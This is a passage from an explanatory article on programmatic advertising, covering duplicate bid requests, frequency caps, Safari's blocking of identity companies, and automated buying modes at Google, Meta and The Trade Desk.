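Duplicates also use up the limited number of requests a DSP accepts per second. If it receives ten copies of one slot, it has room for nine fewer other slots.

Exchanges narrow the choice further by holding back some bid requests. The system that Shianifar and colleagues tested on Huawei's exchange predicts each DSP's bids from the previous seven days of logs and is retrained daily. Its predictions average over all of a DSP's campaigns. If a new campaign wants slots that its DSP has rarely bid on, the exchange will probably hold back many requests for them at first. It forwards every request with at least a small probability, so the system can detect the change in bidding. Meanwhile, the trader sees the campaign spending slowly, and nothing in its settings explains why.

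Which requests were dropped mattered more than the reduction itself. In a simulation based on old auction logs, dropping 35% of requests at random reduced the highest bids by 35%, while the trained system dropped the same share and raised them by 1.5%. In the live trial, the highest bids fell by 4.9%, but revenue rose. Most of the requests the system dropped were for low-revenue slots, where a winning bid on Huawei's exchange led to a displayed ad only about one time in twenty. In the trial's last week, mid-priced slots had the largest revenue gain, 10.5%.

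The exchange's revenue gain was 4.6% in the last fourteen days but 2.9% over the full 20, which include a first week when the DSPs were still adjusting. The researchers work for Huawei and measured what the exchange earned, so the trial doesn't show whether advertisers got better value. Clicks rose 3.0% over the last fourteen days while impressions fell 1.5%, which suggests the remaining slots were somewhat better.

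Amazon also screens supply in advance through its Certified Supply Exchange programme, and traders choose their paths from what has passed.

### The voluntary rules on duplicates

Filtering removes duplicate requests after they have been sent. In April 2026 IAB Tech Lab set up a Programmatic Governance Council to agree on shared rules for auctions, and the council made duplicates its top priority. Its members include the agency groups Omnicom, WPP and Dentsu, the publishers Hearst and News Corp, the SSPs Magnite and PubMatic, and The Trade Desk and Amazon Ads.

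*IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council published its first set of rules on 16 September. Under these rules, companies should include a SupplyChain object in every bid request, keep their ads.txt and sellers.json files up to date, and send each partner only one request per slot for each technical connection or partner domain. Buyers should also be able to tell which company started a request, so they can recognise duplicates from different wrappers.

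The rules let every company choose its partners, so a newspaper with 25 SSPs can follow them exactly and a DSP can still receive 25 requests for one slot, one from each SSP. The rules would remove copies that a single partner sends, but the trader would still have to choose among the 25.

Compliance is voluntary. The comment period closed on 16 October 2026, and IAB Tech Lab does not appear to have issued a final version since. A DSP could enforce the rules before then by refusing requests that lack a chain. According to Playwire, DSPs already block many resold paths.

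### Who chooses the paths now

For most advertisers, the agency makes the important choices. Only the company that holds the account with the DSP can negotiate special terms with an SSP, and SSPs negotiate seriously only with large buyers. In the ANA's report, Jounce says an advertiser must spend $50 million to $100 million a year to qualify for a direct contract. The average advertiser in the study spent about $6 million in five months, or about $14 million a year, which is too little to qualify.

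Agencies can use the combined spending of all their clients to get lower fees. Andrew Meaden of GroupM told AdExchanger that the agency group had dramatically cut its number of partners and got better benefits and more transparency from the rest. The investigations firm Kroll, which interviewed people in the industry for the ANA, warned that a contract that suits an agency's clients as a whole may not suit an individual client. An advertiser should ask its agency whether the SSP's discounts and incentives reach the client's account or stay with the agency.

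A trader working under such a contract mostly carries it out. The DSP account may already have the preferred SSPs selected, and a trader who wants to add another needs a reason. The trader is still the person most likely to notice that a campaign has lost a publisher it needs.

DSPs have begun to build their own paths. Through OpenPath, The Trade Desk connects directly to publishers and bypasses the SSP. Criteo and Amazon, which also run their own buying software, have had direct connections to publishers for years. Direct paths are appealing because they remove the SSP's fee. But The Trade Desk also chooses which path each bid takes, and it has a commercial interest in bringing more publishers and spending into its own system. On a direct path, no independent SSP takes part in the sale or keeps a record to compare with the DSP's.

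Viant, another DSP, offers fee-free deals. A DSP that gives up the fee on one path can still earn from the rest of an advertiser's spending, so the offer may be meant to win business from larger rivals. The advertiser needs to know which fee has been removed, because dropping the SSP's charge makes little difference if the DSP raises its own or the publisher asks a higher price.

Stagwell's purchase of Freestar combines an agency group with a company that manages ad sales for publishers. Stagwell's agencies can offer clients a short path to Freestar's publishers, and the group could profit from both the buying and the selling of those ads. Clients may well get a good price, but their agency would no longer be neutral when advising them on this path.

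A trader can test any of these direct paths by buying the same publisher's slots through both that path and an ordinary one for two weeks, with the same targeting and similar bids. The trader then compares the cost per thousand impressions that pass the quality tests. If the direct path is no cheaper, the saved fee has gone to someone other than the advertiser. It may have gone to the publisher, which some advertisers would welcome, but only the publisher can confirm how much it received.

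## Setting frequency caps

Site lists, deals and supply paths determine which slots a campaign may buy. A frequency cap limits how many of those slots can go to the same person, so the DSP has to recognise that person from one page to the next. Changes to browsers and phones have made this harder every few years, and Apple made it harder again in September 2026.

### What a cap is set on

A trader who types "3 per day" into a DSP also has to choose whether the cap applies to one ad, a line item, a campaign or all the advertiser's campaigns. Caps at the lower levels add up. If a campaign has four line items, each capped at 3 a day, one person can see 12 ads a day unless the campaign has its own cap.

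The trader also chooses whether the cap applies to a device, a person or a household. The DSP recognizes each of these only by an identifier, such as a browser cookie, a phone's advertising ID, a code derived from an email address or, for a household, often the home's internet address. A cap per person is therefore a cap per identifier, or per group of linked identifiers.

The period of a cap matters as much as the number. Caps of 21 a week and 3 a day allow the same total, but the weekly cap lets a campaign show someone all 21 ads on Monday morning. Traders often combine periods, say 1 an hour, 3 a day and 10 a week, and each ad must fit within all of them. With a cap of 3 a day, a DSP that resets its counts at midnight can show someone three ads at 23:50 and three more at 00:10, while a DSP that counts over the last 24 hours would not show the second three.

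### How the DSP counts

On the web, the exchange and the DSP identify the same browser by different cookies. They link the two beforehand, a process called cookie matching, so that the exchange can include the DSP's identifier in the bid request. The DSP uses that identifier to count each campaign's impressions separately, so when one campaign reaches its cap, another in the same DSP can still bid.

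The DSP adds one to the count once it learns that the ad ran. Google planned to extend instant notices of wins and losses to all app and web traffic on 19 October 2026, according to its *2026 Authorized Buyers releases archive* (2026). Even instant notices can come too late, because a page that loads eight ad slots at once sends eight sets of bid requests before any auction has finished. A DSP with a cap of 3 and a count of 0 could bid on all eight slots and win them.

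A DSP can avoid this by adding to the count when it bids and subtracting when it loses, but it will then miss some impressions it could have bought. If it has a 20% chance of winning each auction and stops after three open bids, it will win an average of 0.6 impressions on that page, although the trader allowed three.

### What a cap frees

Suppose a campaign shows 380 impressions to 100 people. Ten of them see the ad 20 times each, and the other 90 see it twice. The campaign report gives an average of 3.8 showings per person, which looks moderate. This is what different caps would do:

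| Cap | Shown to the 10 heavy viewers | Shown to the other 90 | Impressions freed | Share of the 380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 | 180 | 150 | 39% |
| 2 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 47% |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 280 | 74% |

Suppose a campaign with a cap of 20 delivers 380 impressions to 100 people, of whom 10 see the ad 20 times each and 90 see it twice. That cap does little to limit repetition. Lowering it to 5 frees 150 impressions without affecting the 90 ordinary viewers, and lowering it to 2 frees only 30 more. Going from 2 to 1 frees another 100, but 90 of those come from halving what the ordinary viewers see. If the same 380 impressions had gone to 190 people twice each, the average would be 2, and no cap above 1 would change anything. To choose a cap, the trader needs to know how impressions are distributed across people, which the average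 doesn't show.

How many new viewers the saved money can reach depends on the price of their impressions. At equal prices, the 150 impressions could reach 75 more people twice each. But heavy viewers are often found on cheap pages. If their impressions have a CPM of $1 and those for new viewers have a CPM of $3, the 15 cents saved buys 50 impressions, enough to reach 25 people twice each.

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites produce the most extreme versions of this pattern, partly because they keep replacing ads while a reader stays on the page. In 2024 the research firm Adalytics found that the supermarket chain Kroger had paid at a rate of $5,491 per thousand people reached to show ads to one reader on such a site. The cable company Comcast had paid at a rate of $2,628 in a single page visit, according to Digiday's *Adalytics report exposes the intricacies of made-for-advertising sites*.

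At those rates, about $5.49 was spent on Kroger's reader and $2.63 on Comcast's. Digiday doesn't give the number of ads or their prices, but the readers almost certainly received repeated ads. At a CPM of $10, an ad costs one cent, so they would have received about 549 and 263 ads. Even at a CPM of $50, they would have received about 110 and 53.

Adalytics picked these cases to make a point, so they aren't evidence of what happens on an average visit, but they do show that no effective cap was limiting the ads. Adalytics suggested that caps may fail on MFA sites, or that buyers may be reluctant to use them on slots they regard as cheap reach. The second explanation is easy to understand, because a low CPM can hide a high cost per person reached. Adalytics saw no ads on MFA sites from two DSPs, The Trade Desk's and Walmart's. Excluding such sites from a campaign prevents this repetition more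 reliably than a cap can, because the DSP needs only the site's name and doesn't have to recognise the visitor.

### How a cap leaks

If a DSP has a cap of 3 ads a day but can't link a person's phone, work laptop and home tablet, it counts each device separately and can show that person up to 9 ads a day. If the advertiser also buys through a second DSP with the same cap, and that DSP can't link the devices either, the limit rises to 18. Both DSPs have applied the cap correctly, and each one's report shows a maximum of 3.

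The person reaches the maximum of 18 only if both DSPs win enough auctions on every device. How many people come near that maximum depends mostly on the size of the campaign. Suppose two platforms each reach 500 of the same 1,000 people, independently of each other. About 250 people are on both and can see up to double the cap. If each platform reaches only 50, the expected overlap is two or three people, and sharing counts would make almost no difference. Advertisers that buy heavily on several platforms at once benefit most from a common count.

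Advertisers that buy on several platforms also find it hardest to get a single cap across them. Social networks, search engines and large video services count exposures on their own systems, and a DSP outside them cannot add their counts to its own. An advertiser can move more of its buying into one DSP, so that the DSP's cap covers more of the ads people see. It can also divide the limit, for example by setting a cap of 2 on each of two platforms to keep the total to 4. But a person who uses only one of those platforms will then see the ad at most twice, even though the advertiser would allow four exposures.

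Some requests carry no identifier, and the DSP can either bid on them without a limit or decline. Google's DSP counts such requests among those a campaign loses, so a cap there also excludes people whose browsers send no identifier, however few ads they have seen. If a quarter of the eligible requests lack an identifier, a cap of 50 a day, which almost nobody would reach, could still remove a quarter of the campaign's supply. The trader may see slow spending and raise the cap to 100, which changes nothing because the missing identifier stops the bid.

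Several people may watch the same streaming television, so the DSP usually caps ads per household. A cap of 4 may mean one person sees the ad four times or four people each see it once. A streaming service may also fill a single ad break from its own sales staff, a guaranteed deal and several SSPs. An advertiser that buys through more than one of these routes can appear twice in a break even if each buyer keeps to its cap. Only the service's ad server has data on the whole break, so only the service can reliably prevent the repeat.

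Guaranteed deals work poorly with caps on any screen, because the DSP is committed to taking the agreed volume and every request it declined to stay under a cap would leave it short. A buyer who wants to limit repetition should write the limit into the deal, so that the publisher applies it when choosing which impressions to send.

### Apple's blocking in Safari

Most of the trouble with identifiers began on Apple's devices. In March 2020, Safari started blocking all third-party cookies, which ad companies use to recognise a browser across sites. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before using the phone's advertising ID, which made it much scarcer, according to eCommerce Fastlane's *Paid Media Updates*. "Safari is where digital advertising goes to die," Mathieu Roche, head of the identity company ID5, said of the cookie block in AdExchanger's *Apple's Safari Cut Off All Workarounds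 For Cross-Site Tracking*.

ID5 and its competitors built a replacement for the cookie out of email addresses. When a reader logs in to a newspaper or signs up for a newsletter, an outside company on the page collects the address, turns it into a code and sends the code back to the page. The code is the same wherever the reader gives that address. This is better than a cookie for frequency capping because a DSP can count the ads shown on a reader's phone and laptop together. It works only for people who have given an address, and it also lets companies build a profile of someone's reading across unrelated sites.

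iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026, and The Trade Desk could no longer serve ads to people who used Safari on it, as Hercher (2026) reported in *Apple’s Latest Operating System Blocks The Trade Desk From Serving Ads*. Other companies on the same block were ID5, LiveRamp, Permutive and Audigent, along with The Trade Desk's own email-based identifier, Unified ID 2.0, according to Hercher (2026), in *Apple Has Far-Reaching Plans To Block Hundreds Of Programmatic Data Companies*.

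*Safari 27 blocks The Trade Desk's ads via 11 lines* (Rijo, 2026) traces the blocking to a change in WebKit, the open-source engine inside Safari. The ticket for the change, *Unconditionally block requests going to certain domains* (Wolfe, 2026), is dated 13 February and gives no reason. The new code checks each outgoing request against a list of domains that Apple keeps out of the public repository. It runs before an older check that exempts certain domains, so a domain on Apple's list loses that exemption. The block covers the whole registered domain. The Trade Desk requested and delivered its ads from addresses under adsrvr.org, so Safari stopped the ads as well as any tracking from that domain.

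AppleInsider's *Apple's escalating crackdown on ad vendors is catching some innocent victims* (2026) suggested on 7 October that blocking the ads may have been a mistake. Rijo (2026) reported in *ADOTAT* that The Trade Desk got a fix after 13 days, while ID5 was still on the list on 14 October. Roche said regulators should look at the block.

Apple's engineers then explained their purpose in a post on the WebKit site, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *WebKit Blocking Identity Resolution Infrastructure*. They say that some companies operate unseen on pages where people type their email addresses, and that Safari now blocks those companies' domains so that the addresses never reach them. The post lists the version 27 releases for iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision headset, which confirms that Macs are included, a point previously in doubt. Removing the block on The Trade Desk's ads therefore fits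 Apple's stated aim, and ID5 has less reason to expect the same treatment.

It is less clear how far the list will grow. Rowena Lam of IAB Tech Lab wrote on 13 October that a coming update would let Apple add companies remotely, and that Apple gives them no notice and no formal way to appeal. Rijo (2026) found no confirmation that Apple could already do so (*IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*). Lam advises publishers to run bidding and identification on their own servers, outside the browser, but gives no figures for the speed and privacy gains she promises. This might restore some counting, but a publisher's server can identify its own readers and would still need a shared identifier to count them on other sites.

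While Safari blocked The Trade Desk's ads, the company's customers could not reach Safari readers through it, whatever caps they had set. The blocking of identity companies, by contrast, makes frequency counts less accurate. Suppose a reader gave the same email address to a newspaper on an iPhone and to a recipe site on an Android tablet. The DSP may now count that reader as two people, or count them on only one of the devices. This affects only people whom the email codes used to cover, since the rest of Safari's users had gone uncounted for years.

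In July 2026 Google announced an experiment with another approach, "ID bridging", for traffic without third-party cookies, such as visits from Safari and Firefox. It planned to make the feature generally available at the end of October. The system uses signals in the ad request, which Google does not name, to infer which known cookie belongs to the visitor, and puts the matching identifier in the bid request. It excludes the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

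An inferred match can be wrong in either direction. If the system assigns two housemates to one cookie, they share a count and each sees fewer ads than the trader intended. If it fails to connect a person's two browsers, that person can see twice as many as intended. Google marks inferred, or "bridged", identifiers in one field of the bid request, but by default it also puts them in the ordinary field for the buyer's identifier. DSPs can refuse them in the ordinary field. The cap setting doesn't show whether bridged identifiers count towards the cap, so the trader has to ask the DSP's operator.

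### What experiments say about repetition

Even with perfect counting, the trader would still have to choose the number. Three is a popular choice, but the basis for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 1972 Herbert Krugman, a researcher at General Electric, argued that three exposures might be enough, but he meant three stages of response, not three showings: wondering what the ad is, wondering whether it matters, and being reminded. In his account, a person could ignore an ad many times before reaching the second stage.

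Campaign reports can't show the effect of repeating an ad. People who see an ad 20 times usually spend a lot of time online, and they may buy more or less than others for reasons unrelated to the ad. Some see it often because the advertiser is targeting visitors who nearly bought. To measure the effect, researchers need to randomly assign who sees the ad more often.

In *Location, Location, Location: Repetition and Proximity Increase Advertising Effectiveness*, Garrett Johnson, Randall Lewis and David Reiley describe an experiment at Yahoo with about 3 million people who were customers of both Yahoo and a national retailer. They randomly assigned people to see the retailer's ads, an equal mix of the retailer's ads and unrelated ones, or only unrelated ads. Sales were higher in the group assigned only the retailer's ads than in the group assigned the mix. But purchases vary so much between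 people that the estimates are imprecise even with a sample this large. The participants also already knew the retailer, so an unknown company might get a different result.

Lewis also studied campaigns on Yahoo's front page in *Worn-Out or Just Getting Started?* (2014), using chance differences in how often people saw the ads. Some campaigns' click rates fell quickly as people saw the ad again, while others kept drawing clicks over many showings. Clicks are a poor stand-in for sales, but this variation counts against using one cap for every campaign.

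The evidence is clearer on how to space ads. *Effect of Temporal Spacing Between Advertising Exposures* (Navdeep Sahni, 2015) reports experiments on a restaurant search site that randomly varied when and how often people saw restaurants' ads. People were more likely to buy from a restaurant when its earlier ads had been spread out rather than close together, even if spreading them moved some further from the moment of purchase. Sahni's explanation is that a reminder does more once the memory of an earlier ad has begun to fade. People choose restaurants quickly and often, so the best interval for car ads could be quite different.

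None of these experiments tested a cap of 3 a day against a cap of 5. They give some support to short-period caps, which force showings apart, and little to any particular total. The total depends on the price of an impression and on how fast the effect fades, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a sale earns $40 and the first showing raises the chance of a sale by 0.02 percentage points. A thousand first showings are then worth 1,000 × 0.0002 × $40 = $8. If each later showing is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the advertiser should stop when the value drops below the CPM:

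| Each showing is worth | Showings worth buying at a $4 CPM | Showings worth buying at a $2 CPM |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the one before | 2 | 4 |
| 90% of the one before | 7 | 14 |

Lewis's results suggest that real campaigns may differ by at least this much. The calculation also assumes that the campaign has run out of new people. If it can still reach new people at the same price, a first showing worth $8 beats any repeat, and the best cap is 1. But if an ad does nothing until people have seen it several times, a low cap wastes the whole budget. Caps in the low single digits are a reasonable guess between these cases, but the experiments don't show that they are right.

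### Letting the software recommend the number

The right cap varies by campaign and price, so it makes sense to let software estimate it. The Trade Desk's *Q2 2026 release highlights* (2026) show frequency settings based on recommendations, along with a dashboard of "frequency savings", which covers the impressions and money saved and the additional households reached. An AI agent can also change the settings itself. The Trade Desk also planned a tool to edit reach and frequency settings across many ad groups (its name for line items) at once.

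A recommendation of this kind could improve on a fixed cap by treating people differently. A fixed cap of 5 allows the same number of showings for a person who responded to the second and for one who has ignored four. Software can also raise the limit when slots are cheap and lower it when they are expensive, as the table implies. But unless it learns from random variation, it has the same problem as a campaign report. If the advertiser shows the most ads to people who were about to buy anyway, high frequency will go with high sales, and the software will recommend more of it.

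The savings figure also depends on how many impressions the campaign would have bought without the recommendation, which nobody observes. If the trader's old cap was 50, almost any sensible cap would show large savings, and much of the gain would come from dropping the careless old one. The software works from the exposures it can recognise, so the households it counts as newly reached may include some that have already seen the ad on a social network, or that it has recorded under another identifier.

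The trader still has to decide what the software should aim for. Reaching as many households as possible and getting the most sales call for different frequencies, and a product launch may deserve more repetition than a reminder about a familiar brand. The trader also chooses which campaigns and channels share one count, which matters more than the cap itself if a viewer sees the same ad on television and on a phone. Advertisers also have reasons to limit frequency that sales models don't include. A charity or a funeral company may not want to appear ten times in an evening even if the tenth showing pays for itself, so it is still worth setting a hard maximum above the recommended frequency.

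## Handing the settings to automated buying modes and AI agents

Software that recommends a frequency cap leaves every other setting to the trader. In automated buying modes, however, the buyer supplies a goal, a budget and some ads, and the platform picks the ad slots, the bids and often the audience. Google, Meta and The Trade Desk each run such a system, and in 2026 all three changed what buyers can set.

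Google's Performance Max buys ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Discover and Maps, on partner search sites, and on the outside sites and apps of the Google Display Network. *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as one campaign that replaces separate campaigns for each channel. Advantage+ is Meta's name for its automated campaign settings on Facebook, Instagram and Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps and sites. In The Trade Desk's DSP, Performance Mode gives most of the work to the company's AI, Koa, and Control Mode leaves it to the trader.

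| Setting | Performance Max | Meta sales campaigns | Performance Mode | Control Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and budget | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Sites and placements | Exclusions only, on a list for the whole account | A few blocks for the whole account; otherwise bid cuts of up to 90% | Trader's targeting rules | Trader's targeting rules |
| Split between channels | High or low priority, with an optional cap on low | Software, with bid adjustments | Software, unless the trader overrides it | Trader |
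| Audience | Hints, plus some exclusions | No detailed targeting exclusions since January 2025 | Trader's targeting, which the software can expand | Trader |
| Bids | Software, towards a target cost or return | Software, with bid adjustments | Software, unless the trader overrides it | Trader |

### Google: one exclusion list for the whole account

Performance Max has no inclusion lists, so advertisers can only exclude placements, meaning sites, apps, and YouTube channels or videos. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Clarifies Docs Around Placement Exclusions After Confusion* reproduces a reply in which Google confirms that Performance Max uses one exclusion list for the whole account, with no separate lists for individual campaigns. A company that advertises both beer and toys from one account therefore has to apply the same exclusions to both.

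An account's exclusion list can hold up to 65,000 entries, according to Google's *Exclude placements at the account level*, and an agency's manager account can add three lists of up to 250,000 each. New entries usually take effect within 12 hours. PPC Land (2026) reported the list as a new feature in January, but Google's page dates the list's extension to partner search sites to March 2024.

If an advertiser excludes example.com, Google also blocks its subdomains, but excluding www.example.com leaves some subdomains open. An advertiser who excluded www.forbes.com might therefore still buy ads on the www3.forbes.com slideshow pages that Adalytics described. On partner search sites, exclusions don't cover subdomains at all. As in Google's DSP, advertisers can't exclude youtube.com, but they can block individual channels.

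In October 2026 Google added a second kind of control, which lets buyers mark channels as high or low priority and limit each low-priority channel to a percentage of the average daily budget. Google's own channels count as one group, so a buyer can favour them over the Display Network but can't favour search over YouTube. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, wrote that the system funds high-priority channels fully, within the campaign's target cost or return, before it spends on the others.

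Whether the percentage cap binds therefore depends on how much Google's own channels can absorb. Suppose a campaign has $1,000 a day and caps the Display Network at 10%:

- If Google's channels can spend all $1,000 within the target, nothing is left for the Display Network, and removing the cap would change nothing.
- If they can spend only $700, the cap holds the Display Network to about $100 and leaves $200 unspent. Without the cap, up to $300 could go there.

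Google calls the cap "best effort". Marvin also said that buyers can set partner search sites to 0% (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%*). Her answers conflicted with Google's help pages on other points, such as whether buyers can change the caps through their own software. A buyer with a strict rule against a partner site should also put the site on the exclusion list.

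Google has given buyers other controls back. In 2025 it added negative keywords, which keep ads away from searches containing certain words, and reports on search terms and channels. In 2026 it let advertisers exclude their own customer lists, so a company that wants only new buyers can stop paying to reach existing ones, according to Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google opens PMax household income exclusions to select advertisers* that in November some advertisers could also exclude any of seven household income brackets in a trial, although Google's help page still listed only age and gender. Unlike these exclusions, the hints about likely customers guide the system's learning, and ads can still go to people outside them.

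Google can also change what a campaign buys while its settings stay the same. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Performance Max may stop serving brand searches*, Performance Max may stop showing ads on searches for an advertiser's own name and leave those searches to dedicated search campaigns. Google announced no date for this, no setting for it and no report that would show it. An advertiser that runs only Performance Max could lose its ads on searches for its own name, or could save money on clicks it would have got for free.

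### Meta: a lower bid in place of a block

Meta, by contrast, is removing the control for choosing placements. Advertisers began to report on 25 August 2026 that it was disappearing from their accounts (PPC Land, 2026), and Meta later documented the change on its help pages. According to *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026), the change applies to sales, leads, app promotion and engagement campaigns, and also removes exclusions for devices and operating systems. Meta is making the change gradually, so some accounts still have the old checkboxes.

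Buyers now have "value rules", which raise the bid for a placement by up to 1,000% or lower it by up to 90%. The rules cover seven placements, including Facebook Feed, Instagram Reels and Audience Network as a whole. If Meta's system would normally bid a CPM of $8 for an Audience Network slot, the largest cut lowers the bid to $0.80. At that bid it loses most auctions but still wins the slots that nobody else values above $0.80, which may be the ones the advertiser least wants. PPC Land also reported that, before this change, Meta was already steering 5% of spending to excluded placements in sales and leads campaigns.

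Jon Loomer, who trains advertisers to use Meta, thinks the change matters far less than it sounds. In *What Does the Removal of Placement Control Mean?* (2026), he argues that advertisers should have been using value rules all along. That works for advertisers who object to a placement because it performs poorly, since a value rule can lower the bid so that the campaign buys the slot when the price is low enough to pay off. It doesn't work for a bank whose compliance department has banned a placement outright, because a lower bid can still win the slot.

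That bank can still block Audience Network and a few other placements across its whole account. It can also choose an awareness or traffic campaign, where Meta still allows manual selection, but then the system optimizes for attention or visits when the bank wants sales.

### The Trade Desk's two modes

In The Trade Desk's announcement of the two modes, Performance Mode makes Koa a "full co-pilot". Traders define the goal, the targeting and the "seed", a sample of the people the advertiser wants more of. Koa then applies a bundle of features, which The Trade Desk's *Performance Mode* lists:

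- Koa Optimizations adjusts bids and favours the slots it expects to work best.
- Audience Unlimited adds data from outside providers.
- Predictive Clearing shades the bids.
- Identity Alliance links the devices that belong to one person.

The trader can see which optimizations Koa has applied and where the ads ran, and can override Koa's bid adjustments at any time. The company recommends this mode.

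In Control Mode, the trader manages bids, spending and optimizations by hand. Koa still makes recommendations, and the trader buys features one at a time. Digiday's *The Trade Desk is changing how advertisers buy* reports that Control Mode became the platform's default on 20 February 2026, when both modes were still in a closed trial. Advertisers had to commit at least $20,000 to $30,000 to use either mode. Tom Swierczewski of the agency Goodway Group said the algorithm needs about that much spending to collect enough impressions to learn from.

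The pricing favours Performance Mode. Audience Unlimited costs 3.3% or 4.4% of impression costs in Control Mode, depending on the tier, and nothing extra in Performance Mode. The Trade Desk says advertisers who buy outside data in the ordinary way typically spend nearly 20% of their media costs on it, so both modes could be much cheaper for heavy users of data. Some advertisers in Control Mode get Audience Unlimited free for 12 months, after which they have to pay the percentage, give up the service or move to Performance Mode.

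### What one price hides

In Performance Mode, The Trade Desk merges the costs of media, data and its fee-based features into one CPM. An invented campaign shows what a buyer loses:

| Part of the price | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Ad slots | $7.00 | $5.50 |
| Data | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| The platform's share | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| CPM the buyer sees | $10.00 | $10.00 |

A trader who sees only $10.00 in both months has no reason to ask what changed. With separate figures, the trader would notice that the slots had become 21% cheaper and ask why. Koa might be bidding better or might have moved to worse sites, but the platform kept the $1.50 either way.

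The trader also can't compare the price of a newspaper's slots with what another DSP pays for them, or work out how much of the CPM reached the newspaper. The ANA and others recommend comparing supply paths by their fees, but without this information the trader can only guess. A curator's hidden fee causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

The Trade Desk describes Performance Mode as fully transparent, in that traders can see what Koa did to their bids. That is useful, but it doesn't show them who got the money. Ben Kahan of the agency Brainlabs told Digiday that the ability to see where every cent goes had been a major selling point of The Trade Desk. Another executive expected the company's profits to grow as its automation improved. None of this shows that The Trade Desk takes a larger share in Performance Mode. It may take a smaller one, but buyers can't tell from their bill.

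### Why the default matters more than the option

A default applies to every campaign in which nobody changes it, so it affects how many campaigns use a feature even though traders can change it either way. Suppose an agency sets up 200 campaigns a year and its traders change a given setting in 20 of them. The feature will run in 20 campaigns if it is off by default and in 180 if it is on.

This is why the default on 20 February was important. If The Trade Desk had made its recommended mode the default, most buyers would have lost the itemised bill without deciding to. Instead, buyers get the merged price only if somebody chooses it.

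The company's other changes have moved the opposite way. Traders used to switch Koa Optimizations on or off for each dimension of a campaign, such as geography or device. According to PPC Land (2026), a trial that began on 30 April 2026 replaced that switch with three settings, all of which keep Koa Optimizations on. One balances results against spending the budget, one seeks lower prices, and one spends first on the trader's preferred slots. The Trade Desk's *Get more control over Koa Optimizations* says that traders can override Koa by entering bid factors, which are multipliers that raise or lower the bid for a kind of slot, and that an icon shows whether Koa or the user set each dimension. Traders could previously keep Koa out of a dimension by leaving the switch off, but now they have to enter a bid factor.

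From 4 December 2026, Google's new Performance Max campaigns automatically take images for ads from the advertiser's website, even if the advertiser has turned this off for the whole account (Southern, 2026, *Google To Turn On PMax Image Extraction By Default Starting Dec. 4*). Advertisers can still opt out, but they have to do it again for new campaigns. The feature affects what the ads look like, not where they run.

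Traders don't always know who chose a default. In 2025 an anonymous media buyer found that The Trade Desk's software no longer let them create campaigns in its old interface, and took this as pressure from the company to use Kokai, the newer version of the platform. A source familiar with the product told AdExchanger that the buyer's own agency had probably made the switch without telling its staff. AdExchanger's *Critics Say The Trade Desk Is Forcing Kokai Adoption* also reports that some SSPs worried about Kokai turning on OpenPath, The Trade Desk's direct route to publishers, by default. The source said agencies could switch off SP500+, The Trade Desk's selected set of publishers, and that Kokai looked for the most efficient path.

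Defaults can also cost money. In 2026 the agency group Publicis stopped recommending The Trade Desk to its clients. Publicis said an audit had found that The Trade Desk opted users into certain features without consent and charged them improperly, according to EMARKETER's *Publicis and The Trade Desk butt heads*. The Trade Desk denied failing an audit and said it had to keep confidential the data the auditor had requested. It also said Omnicom's reviews had found no issues, while Omnicom declined to comment, according to Campaign Asia's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits 'have not identified any issues'*.

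Both accounts could be true, since the reviews covered different clients and possibly different contracts. The two companies also compete for influence over advertisers, because The Trade Desk has been signing more deals directly with them. The Trade Desk told reporters that all the AI features were opt-in when it released its next update, Zuma, in August.

### Is the software better at it?

One argument for handing over the settings is the number of choices involved. Jeff Green, The Trade Desk's chief executive, said that a buyer who wants to double a $500,000 campaign could change 10,000 things. A trader who sets bids by hand usually adjusts for one factor at a time, adding 20% for phones and taking off 10% for the evening. A model can learn that phone ads do well in the evening in one city and badly in another. It also learns from data the trader never sees, such as how other campaigns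 have performed in the same ad slot.

Many advertisers also want less work. Campaigns on The Trade Desk take time to set up, and Digiday reports that agencies find that time hard to justify to clients. Shirley Marschall, an advertising technology consultant, said most advertisers want "an easy button". An agency executive told Digiday that Google and Meta had proved platforms perform far better when buyers give them more signals and trust their automation.

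The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than 70% of the world's advertising spending, and 80% of America's, will go through self-service platforms where AI materially influences buying, cost and results. This category is very broad and would probably include Control Mode, where a model also helps to set prices, so the forecast doesn't imply that buyers will have given up their settings.

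The executive's word "proved" is too strong for the figures the platforms cite, because the platforms produced them:

| Who measured | What the company compared | Result it reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Trade Desk | 62 campaigns using the updated Koa Optimizations | 32% better cost per acquisition |
| The Trade Desk | Campaigns on Kokai, across the platform | 27% lower cost per acquisition |
| The Trade Desk | A pacing system for live events against its standard one | 49% more bids, 99% of budget spent |
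| Meta | Campaigns without detailed targeting exclusions | 22% better performance |

The first figure comes from *Trade Desk says Koa AI in Zuma cuts CPAs 32%* (Rijo, 2026). An average of 32% could mean that nearly every campaign improved by about a third, or that half improved by 64% and the rest not at all. The 27% comes from The Trade Desk's analysis of data from its whole platform, and if the advertisers that moved to Kokai first were also more skilled, their skill would explain some of the difference. The live event test was a direct comparison, but spending 99% of a budget benefits the platform more directly than the advertiser.

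Cost per acquisition has a deeper problem. It divides spending by all the sales credited to the ads, including those that would have happened anyway. Suppose two campaigns spend $10,000 each:

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Sales credited to the ads | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | 100 | 600 |
| Cost per acquisition | $20 | $10 |
| Extra sales | 400 | 400 |
| Cost per extra sale | $25 | $25 |

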